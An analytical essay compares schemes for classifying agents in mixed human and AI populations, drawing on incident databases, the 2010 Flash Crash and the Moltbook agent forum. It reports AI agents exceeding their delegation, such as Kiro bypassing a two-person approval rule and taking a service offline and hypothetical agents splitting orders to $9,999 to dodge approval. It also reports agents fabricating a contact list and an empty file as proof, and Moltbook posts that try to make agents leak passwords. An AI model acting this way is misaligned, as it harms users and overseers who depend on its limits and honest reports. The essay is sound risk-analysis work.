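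After the first question, however, a lone programmer and a company with 10,000 employees follow the same path. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which concerns events that would kill all of humanity, also notes that TASRA has no variable for whether humans help to cause a catastrophe, or how many do. The focus on creators also makes misuse hard to classify. If criminals use an ordinary commercial model to attack a country's hospitals, the model's developer intended no harm, so the answers about it lead to type 2, 3 or 4. To reach type 5, the analyst has to treat the criminals as the creators of whatever they built with the model. Careful analysts could disagree about whether to do that, or about what a company "expected". Critch and Russell illustrate the types with stories but don't report testing whether different people would classify the same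 cases the same way.

### Grading ability and sorting by status

The schemes so far classify events or their sources. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, classify the agents themselves, though only AI systems. They grade each one from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is how far it acts without direction from its principal. Efficacy is how much it can change, and in what kind of environment. Goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them against one another, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. Their four examples are fairly old systems:

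| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each scale is meant to guide a different safeguard. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring, and more efficacy for stricter safety requirements. Complex goals make it harder to verify that the agent is doing what people want, and a general agent may need rules that apply across industries. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that a profile describes a deployed system, so the same model needs a new profile when somebody gives it tools or memory, a change that the label "AI" doesn't capture.

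The efficacy scale shows how hard such grading can be. An agent that can only observe scores 0. For the others, the score amounts to adding 1, 2 or 3 for how much the agent can change to 0, 1 or 2 for the environment:

| | Simulated (0) | Mediated by people (1) | Physical (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited impact (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate impact (2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive impact (3) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

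A robot arm with a few fixed movements can therefore get the same score of 3 as a program whose investment advice thousands of people follow, although the two need very different precautions. AlphaGo gets a 1 because the rules of Go limit what it can do. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe it as having complete mastery of its small domain, which another grader might call comprehensive impact and score as a 3.

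The matrix also does not cover an agent that transfers money through a bank's software. In a mediated environment, an agent affects the world only through people, and in a physical environment, it handles tangible objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as initial guidance and say that all four scales need better measurement.

Even if measured perfectly, the four scales would not capture how an agent chooses. None of them measures willingness to cooperate, which differed sharply between two of the small OpenAI models that Affonso tested. The scales would also be hard to extend to people. Nearly every adult would score at or near the top for generality, so that scale would not distinguish a careful accountant from a reckless one.

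Fourie takes a different approach and asks what *type* of agency something has. The answer has three parts: its nature (legal or moral), its mode (individual or collective) and its locus (human or non-human). They make eight combinations, which Fourie sorts by how widely people accept them:

| | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, legal | a competent adult (conventional) | an animal or an AI system (controversial) |
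| Individual, moral | an adult (conventional) | an AI system (controversial) |
| Collective, legal | a people facing claims for reparations (contested) | a corporation (conventional) |
| Collective, moral | a nation blamed for an atrocity (contested) | a corporation (contested) |

The typology separates a person from a corporation, which the repository's causal taxonomy doesn't. It also covers legal status, which matters for penalties such as fines. But an ordinary adult is both a legal and a moral agent, and so fits two of its combinations. The typology therefore sorts claims about agents, and an analyst who used it to count agents would count most people twice.

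The "non-human" column also groups corporations, animals and software together. The distinction between individual and collective separates a single AI agent from a corporation, but it would not separate a corporation with human staff from a team of AI agents like the consultancy that Shen and colleagues tested. Several of the typology's entries are contested because applying it consistently also depends on settling disputes about collective intention. This is less of a fault for Fourie, whose typology is meant to open up the possibility of legal agency for AI systems without assuming that they are moral agents.

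### Failures between people and AI agents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, built their categories from recorded incidents. They started with 3,754 entries in two public databases of AI failures. Searches for agent products, tags and titles left 950 candidates, and 695 of those involved a real agent whose failure arose in dealings with people. Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what had gone wrong in 200 incidents, grouped them, and revised the groups more than sixteen times. The result is 12 failure modes in three stages:

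| Stage | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| During the interaction | unclear agent role, unclear origin of information, limited visibility, insufficient control, boundary violation |
| When something is wrong | failure goes undetected, no timely intervention, failed attempt to stop or hand over, no effective repair |
| Over time | gradual drift in behaviour, overextended authority, unhealthy dependency |

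Boundary violation was the most common type, with 261 incidents in which the agent did more than the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In a case of overextended authority, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights when it was told to fix a bug. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

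The researchers also recorded how much each agent did by itself. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents, where a person took part in each step, and high in 242. All 12 modes occurred at both levels, but in different forms. When a chatbot oversteps, the result is usually a bad answer or picture, whereas Operator spent the journalist's money. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as on the model.

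This is the only one of the six schemes with published figures for agreement between coders. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.95 for the level of autonomy and between 0.74 (gradual drift) and 0.93 (unclear agent role) for the failure modes. But they had developed the categories together, so the figures may overstate how well new coders would agree after reading the definitions.

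The scheme can count one incident under several of its 12 modes, and the counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident. This suits a designer who wants a list of everything to fix, but the sum can't be used as the total number of failures.

Its categories cover the recorded cases well. In a random sample of 280 entries that the searches had missed, Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 23 that belonged in the study, and all 23 fitted existing modes. If the sample is typical, the searches missed roughly 230 incidents. The study deliberately excludes failures that didn't arise between an agent and a person. Two pricing programs that drive up each other's prices are therefore outside its scope unless the failure affects somebody who uses or encounters them.

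### One incident in six schemes

An invented case shows how much the schemes differ. An online coffee seller uses an AI agent to manage customer accounts. A manager types "get the overdue accounts settled by Friday", meaning that the agent should send reminders. The agent has access to stored payment cards, and it charges a café €4,000 that the café had agreed to pay in instalments, so the café can't pay its staff that week. The seller doesn't require a person to approve large charges, and the manager learns of the charge when the café's owner phones.

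| Scheme | What it sorts | Where the incident goes | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | risks, by main cause | probably "other", unintentional, after deployment | three agents contributed, but there is only one answer for the entity |
| NIST | threats to the organisation doing the assessment | accidental (the manager) or structural (the software) | software can fail but can't choose, and only individuals make mistakes |
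| Critch and Russell | harms to society | nowhere | one café is too small |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | AI systems | the AI agent's profile | the scales grade what the agent can do, whatever the manager typed |
| Fourie | types of agency | up to six of the eight combinations | manager, seller and AI agent can each have legal and moral agency |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | breakdowns between people and AI agents | boundary violation and undetected failure, at high autonomy | the agent exceeded what the manager meant, and nobody noticed in time |

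Some of the disagreement is harmless, because a profile of the software and a description of the breakdown can both be accurate. The disagreement about cause is more serious. In the repository's scheme, a coder who blames the manager would choose "human", and one who blames the software would choose "AI". The choice may depend on whether the coder read the seller's press release or the café owner's complaint. It also determines which risks the case is grouped with. Of the coded risks, 14% are unintentional acts by AI after deployment, 4% are unintentional human acts and 2% are unintentional "other".

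Under NIST's guide, the classification depends on who does the assessment. For the seller, the manager is a user who made a mistake. For the café, the threat came from a supplier, and the guide lists suppliers only as adversaries. Efficacy is also hard to grade, because charging a card requires neither a human go-between nor a physical object.

Changing one fact at a time shows which differences affect each scheme's classification. Suppose first that the manager wanted to ruin the café and told the agent to take the money. Under the repository's scheme, the case becomes intentional and probably "human", and under NIST's guide, the manager becomes an adversarial insider. The case is no longer a boundary violation, because the agent did what its user wanted. The agent's profile and the manager's place in Fourie's typology stay the same, even though the seller would now need to investigate the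 manager.

Suppose instead that no manager was careless and the agent was following a written company policy to charge every overdue account in full. The seller should change the policy, and retraining the manager would achieve nothing. But a coder using the repository's scheme could still choose "human" and "unintentional", as when the manager was careless. NIST's guide has no category for a harmful policy that wasn't meant to do harm. Fourie's typology does classify the seller separately, but it doesn't show that the policy caused the harm.

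If a human clerk had misread the manager's message and charged the card, the café would have lost the same €4,000. Four of the schemes would not apply, because they cover only AI. NIST's guide would classify the mistake as an accidental error by a user, and Fourie's typology would classify the clerk as an individual human. A company could not use the four AI-only schemes to compare how often clerks and AI agents make such mistakes.

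The schemes are also little help in predicting what an agent will do next. Suppose the seller blocks card charges. One AI agent might go back to sending reminders, while another, with the same tools and the same profile, might take the money out of the café's deposit. NIST's guide allows for this kind of shift only among adversaries, and neither agent is one. To tell them apart, the seller would have to watch how each behaves when it meets an obstacle.

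## Sorting agents by what they are seen to do

Classifying agents by behaviour means grouping those that act alike, regardless of what they are or claim to be. Researchers have tried this on two very mixed populations. The first was traders in an American futures market, where accounts had no official roles such as dealer or investor. The second was Moltbook, a social network where every account was supposed to belong to an AI agent but people were behind many of the posts.

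### Six categories of trader

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% and recovered, all within about half an hour. The Flash Crash, which Critch and Russell use as an example of harm with no single responsible party, ran partly through the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, sorted the 15,422 accounts that traded it that day by how much they traded, how far their holdings swung, and whether they mainly bought or sold:

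| Category | Rule | Accounts | Share of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | the 7% of intermediaries with the most trades | 16 | 29% |
| Intermediaries | holdings stay within 1.5% of their end-of-day level, and the final position is at most 5% of the day's trading | 179 | 9% |
| Fundamental buyers | net purchases of at least 15% of the day's trading | 1,263 | 12% |
| Fundamental sellers | net sales of at least 15% of the day's trading | 1,276 | 10% |
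| Small traders | nine contracts or fewer | 6,880 | under 1% |
| Opportunistic traders | everyone else | 5,808 | 40% |

A pension fund that bought 1,000 contracts and sold 200 would be a fundamental buyer, because its net purchase of 800 is two-thirds of the 1,200 it traded. A dealer that bought 5,000 and sold 4,950 would be an intermediary if its holdings also stayed small during the day.

In the 2017 version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues renamed the intermediaries "market makers" and changed the criteria for identifying them. An account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Over those days, its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its daily trading volume, and its holdings during the day typically had to differ from that position by no more than 0.5% of the volume. For an account that trades 5,000 contracts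 a day, these limits are 250 and 25 contracts. The 16 most active accounts that met the criteria were classified as high-frequency traders, with a wide gap in volume between the 16th and the 17th. Each category had the same number of accounts on the day of the crash as in the 2010 version.

Both versions identify high-frequency traders and intermediaries using trades from the three days before the crash. If the researchers had used the day of the crash, a market maker stuck with thousands of unsold contracts that afternoon would have dropped out of the category, and those who remained would have looked calm. The fundamental categories, however, depend on trades from the day itself, so fundamental sellers sold heavily partly by definition. The informative comparison is with how much such accounts sold on the earlier days.

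### What each category did as prices fell

According to the official investigation, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. During the 13 minutes of falling prices, the six categories traded as follows:

| Category | Contracts bought | Contracts sold | Net |
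|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 153,804 | 152,436 | +1,368 |
| Intermediaries | 33,694 | 32,489 | +1,205 |
| Fundamental buyers | 78,359 | 28,694 | +49,665 |
| Fundamental sellers | 10,502 | 94,101 | −83,599 |
| Small traders | 947 | 1,032 | −85 |
| Opportunistic traders | 221,236 | 189,790 | +31,446 |

The fundamental sellers' net sales were about 15 times as large as in the same minutes of the previous three days. Fundamental buyers and opportunistic traders bought nearly all of these contracts, but only after prices had fallen far. The high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 300,000 contracts but ended with hardly more than they started with.

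Near the bottom of the price fall, high-frequency traders were largely trading with each other. In 14 seconds they accounted for about 49% of all trading, more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. It may also have sped up the mutual fund's program, which sold more whenever trading volume rose, even if the increase came only from these traders passing contracts around. Trading then halted automatically for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

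Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in holdings and prices to find out whether traders had changed their behaviour during the crash. Outside the crash, when the price rose by one tick (the smallest possible step), high-frequency traders bought about 31 contracts in the same second and market makers sold about 15. When the price fell, each group did the opposite. During the crash, the figure for high-frequency traders was about 33, a difference well within chance. The figure for market makers shrank to about 1, so they bought almost nothing in the seconds when the price fell.

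The high-frequency traders' pattern therefore did not detectably change as prices fell, although a modest change could have gone unnoticed in only 13 minutes (about 800 seconds) of data. Their same-second response reversed during the recovery, but the change was not significant when all the responses were tested together.

An agent can thus help cause a crash without doing anything new. Selling when the price drops does little damage while market makers are buying, but adds to the fall once they hold back. The 2010 version concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The 2017 version doesn't repeat the claim that they made it worse. It describes a pattern linking holdings and prices but draws no conclusions about cause, because each affects the other.

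### What the trading records leave out

The sorting doesn't show who or what was behind an account. The mutual fund almost certainly counted as a fundamental seller, since it made the largest one-day change in position of any trader that year. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, roughly two-fifths of the category's net sales. People at the fund had decided to sell, the fund owned the position, and a program chose the timing, but the sorting treats them all as one trader. The regulators had to investigate the fund to learn that the program ignored prices, because the fund's category could not show this.

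Opportunistic traders account for the largest share of trading, but the category is the least clearly defined because it holds every account that fits no other. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that it includes firms exploiting price gaps between markets, traders reacting to news, and dealers who hold positions for days. An account's category can also change from one day to the next. The number of opportunistic traders rose from an average of 3,504 on the three earlier days to 5,808 on the day of the crash, but the counts alone don't show how many were newcomers and how many had changed their behaviour.

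The records also contain only completed trades. A market maker who cancels every offer to buy does not appear in them, although such withdrawals could matter as much in a crash as the sales do. The records also do not show why fundamental buyers waited so long and why prices had to fall so far. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that some fundamental buyers may have mistaken the fall for a reaction to economic news. Opportunistic traders may have bought heavily earlier in the day, or may have been unable to use other markets to offset the risk of buying more. Choosing between these explanations would require data from every market involved.

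### Human influence on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum for AI agents, which people could read but were not supposed to join. Agents there soon appeared to be founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and declaring humanity obsolete. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that Meta confirmed in March that it had bought the site. By then, security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and that an unsecured database let anyone post as any agent.

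*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used timing to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at set intervals to read the site and perhaps post. On Moltbook, these intervals were four hours or more. An owner who tells the agent to post immediately disturbs this rhythm. Li measured the disturbance with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give 1.44.

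| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | mixed | 29.9% |
| above 1.0 | human-influenced | 54.8% |

These shares cover 9,838 accounts. Li could not classify the other 82%, which had posted fewer than five times during the two-week study.

Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Posts about consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency came first from accounts with irregular timing, and anti-human manifestos came first from an account classed as mixed. Li could not use timing to classify the accounts behind the other two themes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four accounts drawn at random from all the classified accounts would have about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous ones.

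Li's second test uses a security breach, after which Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and cancelled every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as confirmation that people were running them. But Li also states that agents on a regular schedule resumed before human operators did, and cites a rise in the autonomous share from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. The test can't confirm much if either order of return counts as support. An early return may show only that the owner was paying attention, since every agent needed its owner to reconnect it. Li also gives two dates for the start of the shutdown, 31 January and 1 February, and only the later one fits 44 hours.

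Anti-human content also fell sevenfold after the shutdown, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which Li attributes to the loss of human prompting. But the phrase "my human" became almost four times rarer, even though Li traces it to Moltbook's own instructions to agents. Posts about consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency, which Li attributes to people, fell by less than the phrase did. A fall after the shutdown is therefore a poor sign of human origin, and some of these topics may have gone out of fashion.

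The broader suspicion is still reasonable, given the open database and the number of agents per owner. Li also found clear manipulation by four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments collected. When several of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Nearly all of this happened on 5 February, after which the accounts were almost inactive.

### Does irregular timing point to a person?

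An agent can check a site on a fixed schedule and still post irregularly, because it may read the site and decide not to post. Suppose an agent checks Moltbook every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of its earlier choices. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its checks has a coefficient of about 0.71, which Li would call mixed. It would count as autonomous only if it posted at more than three-quarters of its checks.

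This simple model never gives a value above 1, but other causes can produce one. *Autoreflection* (2026), a reply to Li's method, points out that agents also start when somebody mentions them, and stop when the owner's laptop shuts down or the owner runs out of paid usage. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers scheduled their Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes but restarted some sessions by hand after technical faults, occasionally at a different pace. The agents followed the same routine either way, so the changes in timing came from the faults and the restarts.

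People can also control an agent without disturbing its rhythm. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules before it starts. An agent would count as autonomous by Li's measure even if its owner had told it to preach a religion every four hours. *When Agents Talk* also reports that people could get past the check meant to confirm that an account was an agent, and could post through agents' accounts.

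A program can be irregular too. Before Moltbook introduced the check, a spam campaign produced about 5,000 posts in one minute, far too many for a person to type. Li's analysis puts posts with the same slogan in the most irregular group. That group therefore includes both accounts whose owners step in by hand and scripts that run in bursts.

Behaviour is better evidence of a program than of a person, because programs can do most of what people do online, but people can't do everything programs can. *Autoreflection* accepts that very regular posting around the clock can prove that an account is automated, but that irregular posting can't prove that a human wrote the posts. Very high posting volume is also evidence of automation. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) found a Moltbook account that had posted on average every 3.4 minutes for 15 days. They treat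 such volumes as evidence of automation, but decline to sort accounts into bots and people because they can't verify who is behind them.

Statistics for a whole population may show that a community is unusual, but they don't identify the people in it either. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed about 185,000 active accounts and found many of the statistical patterns of human communities, such as a few accounts producing much of the activity and attention to posts fading over time. They also found differences, such as upvotes growing more slowly than the size of a discussion. Li found that accounts returned each other's comments about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% for similar exchanges in human networks.

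### When to rely on behaviour

A declared identity is of little use when everyone declares the same one, as on Moltbook. It can also hide changes in an agent's behaviour. The mutual fund had sold as many contracts once in the preceding year, but it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. An analyst who knew only the fund's name would have expected the same on 6 May, whereas one who watched the speed of the selling could have seen within minutes that something was different.

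Behaviour is also a better basis for classification when an action is dangerous no matter who performs it. 10a Labs classified 18% of Moltbook posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, including attempts to steal passwords and to make agents install untrusted software. An agent that follows such instructions harms its owner whether a person or another agent wrote them, so a filter can screen the post without identifying its author.

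Agents can fake behaviour, and some kinds are much easier to fake than others. Li argues that a regular rhythm is hard to imitate, but later concedes that an owner could schedule prompts at fixed intervals, which takes little effort. In the futures market, a fund that wanted to pass for a market maker would have to end each day with almost no net position, and so give up the investment it came to make. It could more easily hide its size by splitting a large order into small ones, which Kirilenko and colleagues suspect some fundamental traders of doing. A classification is therefore harder to cheat if it uses behaviour that the agent can't change without giving up its goal.

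Categories can also go out of date without anyone cheating. Kirilenko and colleagues warn that their limits may need adjusting for other markets, although a later method that grouped traders without fixed limits gave broadly similar results. On Moltbook, three-quarters of the accounts that first looked autonomous never posted again, and extending the study from ten days to fourteen made some apparently regular accounts look irregular. The market makers of 2010 are a more serious example. Their behaviour over three calm days correctly identified them as traders who buy when prices fall, but they nearly stopped doing so during the crash.

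Identity matters most when the analyst needs to know how many independent decision-makers there are. An analyst who counted each of Moltbook's claimed agents separately would model 88 times as many decision-makers as there were human accounts behind them, and would badly underestimate how many agents could change their behaviour at once. Identity is also needed to hold someone responsible, and it may be the only information available about a new account with no history.

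Past behaviour predicts an agent's actions least reliably in conditions that have not yet occurred. A shopkeeper who has seen an online rival's software match every price cut for a year still can't tell whether it would match them at a loss if beans became much more expensive.

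## Building a classification for a mixed population

An agent's declared identity and its past behaviour both leave out information needed for risk analysis, such as who pays if something goes wrong. To fill the gaps, an analyst can decide what counts as one agent, record several separate facts about each agent, and then check which agents are likely to fail together.

### What counts as one agent

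A price change at the online coffee seller involves an owner, a company and a program. A model that lists all three as price-setters counts one decision three times. To avoid this, the analyst can start from the decisions that matter and name one agent for each, the person, organisation or program that could change it. In a price war that lasts an afternoon, that agent is the program, because the owner reacts too slowly. The owner is the agent for the decision whether to keep stocking coffee next year.

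Double counting can push a risk estimate in either direction. Suppose that two sellers each have a 10% chance of raising their prices tomorrow, independently of each other, and that a careless analyst adds one seller's software as a third price-setter:

| | At least one raises its price | All raise their prices |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 0.1² = 1% |
| Two sellers plus the software | 1 − 0.9³ = 27% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |

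The mistake overstates the chance that some price goes up. It also makes the more serious event, in which customers have no cheaper option, look ten times less likely than it is.

A company can count as one agent if it settles its internal disagreements before it acts, as a group agent does. If it doesn't, the analyst may have to model its parts separately. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine a retailer with two AI agents. One has to keep products in stock, and the other has to limit the money tied up in stock. The second agent delays orders, so the first marks them all as critical. The second then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets while the retailer loses its bulk discounts. An analyst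 who modelled the retailer as a single profit-seeking agent could not predict the $9,999 orders. A bank that only wants to know whether the retailer will repay a loan can probably still use that model.

The 2025 report covers AI agents inside one organisation. Reid and colleagues extend the analysis to other organisations and the open web in their 2026 report. They count each running copy of an AI agent separately because each works from its own information. They count an agent that a company rents from an AI vendor as one agent that the two firms deploy jointly.

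When a population includes copies of the same agent, a risk model needs to count both the agents that can act and the separate decision rules behind them. The number of agents matters for estimating how much harm the population could do, since a thousand copies can act in a thousand places. Estimates of how many independent mistakes to expect should use the number of decision rules instead, because all the copies choose in the same way.

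### Chains of principals

Each agent's entry should name its principal, then that principal's own principal, and so on up to a person or organisation that a court can hold to account. For example, a café's buying agent may start a second agent to compare prices. The second agent acts for the first, which acts for the café's manager, who acts for the company that owns the café.

Reid and colleagues distinguish between which agent caused some harm and who had authorised that agent. It can be impossible to say which agent caused the harm, even with perfect records, because the harm may result from many actions that were each reasonable. There is usually an answer to who authorised an agent, but organisations lose track of it, for example when several people's agents use one shared account or when one agent serves several people without recording who asked for what. When the chain of authorisation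 crosses from one firm to another, each firm has only its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities for agents, and logs that each firm signs cryptographically so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

The entry should include what each principal has allowed and when the agent last checked, as well as the principals' names. In another of their examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, notices during the negotiations that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. A list of its principals would have been correct throughout, but would not have shown that the agent's authority was out of date. The entry should also show which agents can give instructions to others, because an agent without permission to do something can ask one that has it. Security specialists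 call an agent that carries out such a request a "confused deputy".

How much of the chain an analyst can fill in depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish three, according to the rules that the agents have in common:

- Within one organisation, the analyst can look up every agent's model, instructions and owner, and can count as finely as the problem requires.
- Between organisations that have agreed on shared rules, the analyst knows only what the agreement makes the others disclose. The practical unit is usually the other firm together with its software.
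- On the open web, there may be no common rules, and one party can pose as many. An agent could register several identities that praise each other, so that a buyer who counts recommendations takes it for a popular trader.

In the last case, the gap between Moltbook's claimed agents and its human accounts shows why the analyst should count principals if possible. If that isn't possible, it is safer to treat a cluster of similar accounts as possibly one agent. A company can also move from the first setting to another without deciding to. For example, a customer may send an AI agent to a customer service system built for people, and may not tell the company. The system then includes an agent that the company doesn't control.

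### Recording attributes instead of a label

A single label such as "AI" or "adversary" forces the analyst to choose which fact about an agent matters most. This is one reason why the published schemes put the same overcharged café in such different categories. Separate entries avoid the choice:

| Attribute | What to record | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of entity | person, organisation or software | which penalties could work |
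| Goals | what the agent pursues, and where this differs from what its principal wants | which incentives will change its behaviour |
| Decision rule | best reply, noisy choice, fixed routine, or a range of possibilities | how it will respond to a change |
| Abilities | what it can do, task by task | which scenarios are possible |
| Speed | how fast it notices and acts | whether anyone can step in |
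| Links | whom it watches, instructs or depends on, and with whom it shares a model | how far an error will spread |
| Responsibility | who answers for the harm it does | whom to deter |

Abilities need a separate entry for each task because an AI agent can be excellent at one task and poor at a closely related one. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes an imaginary forecasting agent that predicts seasonal demand accurately but misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. Other agents accept the figure without question, order materials for 105,000 units, rearrange the factory's schedule and book a fleet of trucks. An entry listing the agent only as an "expert forecaster" would not have warned users that it could misread a chart.

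An agent's speed matters mainly relative to the speed of whoever is supposed to step in. A program that can change a price every five minutes can make 288 changes between its owner's daily checks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, a December 2025 paper, likewise predicts that control actions with the wrong timing or duration will be particularly hard to deal with when people and AI systems act at different speeds. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues suggests testing human reviewers by adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch.

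Agents with the same entries can share a row, and an entry can stay blank if no decision depends on it. An analyst therefore doesn't have to turn every combination of attributes into a type. Even with only three possible values for each of the seven attributes, that would produce 3⁷ = 2,187 types of agent, far more than anyone could study.

### Is the kind of entity worth recording?

Classifying agents as people, organisations or software is useful partly because the three differ in how their numbers grow and how long they last. A shop that needs a second person to buy stock has to find and train someone, who will make different mistakes from the first, whereas it can simply copy a software buying agent, along with its faults. Organisations outlast their staff, so a supplier's debts and routines may remain after everyone who agreed to them has left.

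The law also treats them differently. Penalties don't deter AI agents themselves, so any threat has to be directed at somebody further up the chain of principals.

However, agents of one kind can differ more from each other than from agents of another kind. In the last round of Affonso's repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperated more often than Gemini 3 Pro and less often than Claude Opus 4.6. An analyst who knew only that a player was software could have predicted almost nothing about its behaviour. The label may also be false or missing, as on Moltbook.

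A more fundamental objection is that labelling an agent as a person, an organisation or software is redundant. The analyst could instead record whether the agent can be copied, how fast it acts and whom a court can fine. If those entries were complete, the label would add little information and would tempt the analyst to rely on stereotypes.

The entries are rarely complete, and the kind of entity (person, organisation or software) is often the first thing an analyst learns about an agent. It is worth keeping in the classification because it supports a reasonable first guess about speed, copying and legal penalties. It also suggests how soon the other entries will go out of date, since software can change faster than people's habits. But it is a poor guide to goals and decision rules, which the analyst should fill in from evidence about the particular agent or leave open.

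### Agents that fail together

Suppose a bank has five programs that check payments for fraud, and each misses 10% of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five miss the same fraudulent payment is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they are copies with the same blind spots, the probability may be 1 in 10.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Let s be the share of faults in a blind spot that all five checkers have in common. They miss the other faults independently, each with probability q, where s + (1 − s)q = 0.1 so that each checker still misses 10% overall. Then

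P(all five miss) = s + (1 − s)q⁵

| Share of each checker's misses that come from the common blind spot | All five miss |
|---|---|
| none | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 100 |
| all | 1 in 10 |

A small overlap therefore removes most of the benefit of having five checkers. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from s. The bank's staff might also trust the result too much because the checkers agree. In a similar example in the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, five fraud-checking agents built on one model all accept a new kind of fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

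Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap, but recent evidence suggests that much of it remains. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set (random choice would give 33%) and 42% of the time in the second (random choice would give 13%). Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

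The bank needs to know how often two models are wrong together, which these percentages don't show. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that includes this. The measure is the share of cases where both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases where at least one is wrong. If two fraud checkers each miss 10 faults out of 100 and have 6 misses in common, the measure is 6 out of 14, or 43%. If their mistakes were independent, they would have about 1 miss in common, and the measure would be 1 out of 19, or 5%.

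*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been 0.003% even if each model had been right only half the time. In a much smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions.

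Some of this overlap is probably due to questions that are hard for everyone or have a mistake in the answer key. The explanation matters little to the bank, because its checkers fail together either way. Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of those rejections were necessarily mistakes, since the models may partly have agreed about who was really unsuitable.

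Agents can also pass an error to one another. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, a Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The agents ran on different models, so an analyst who checked only for shared software would have missed the danger. The entry for links therefore has to include shared files as well as shared models.

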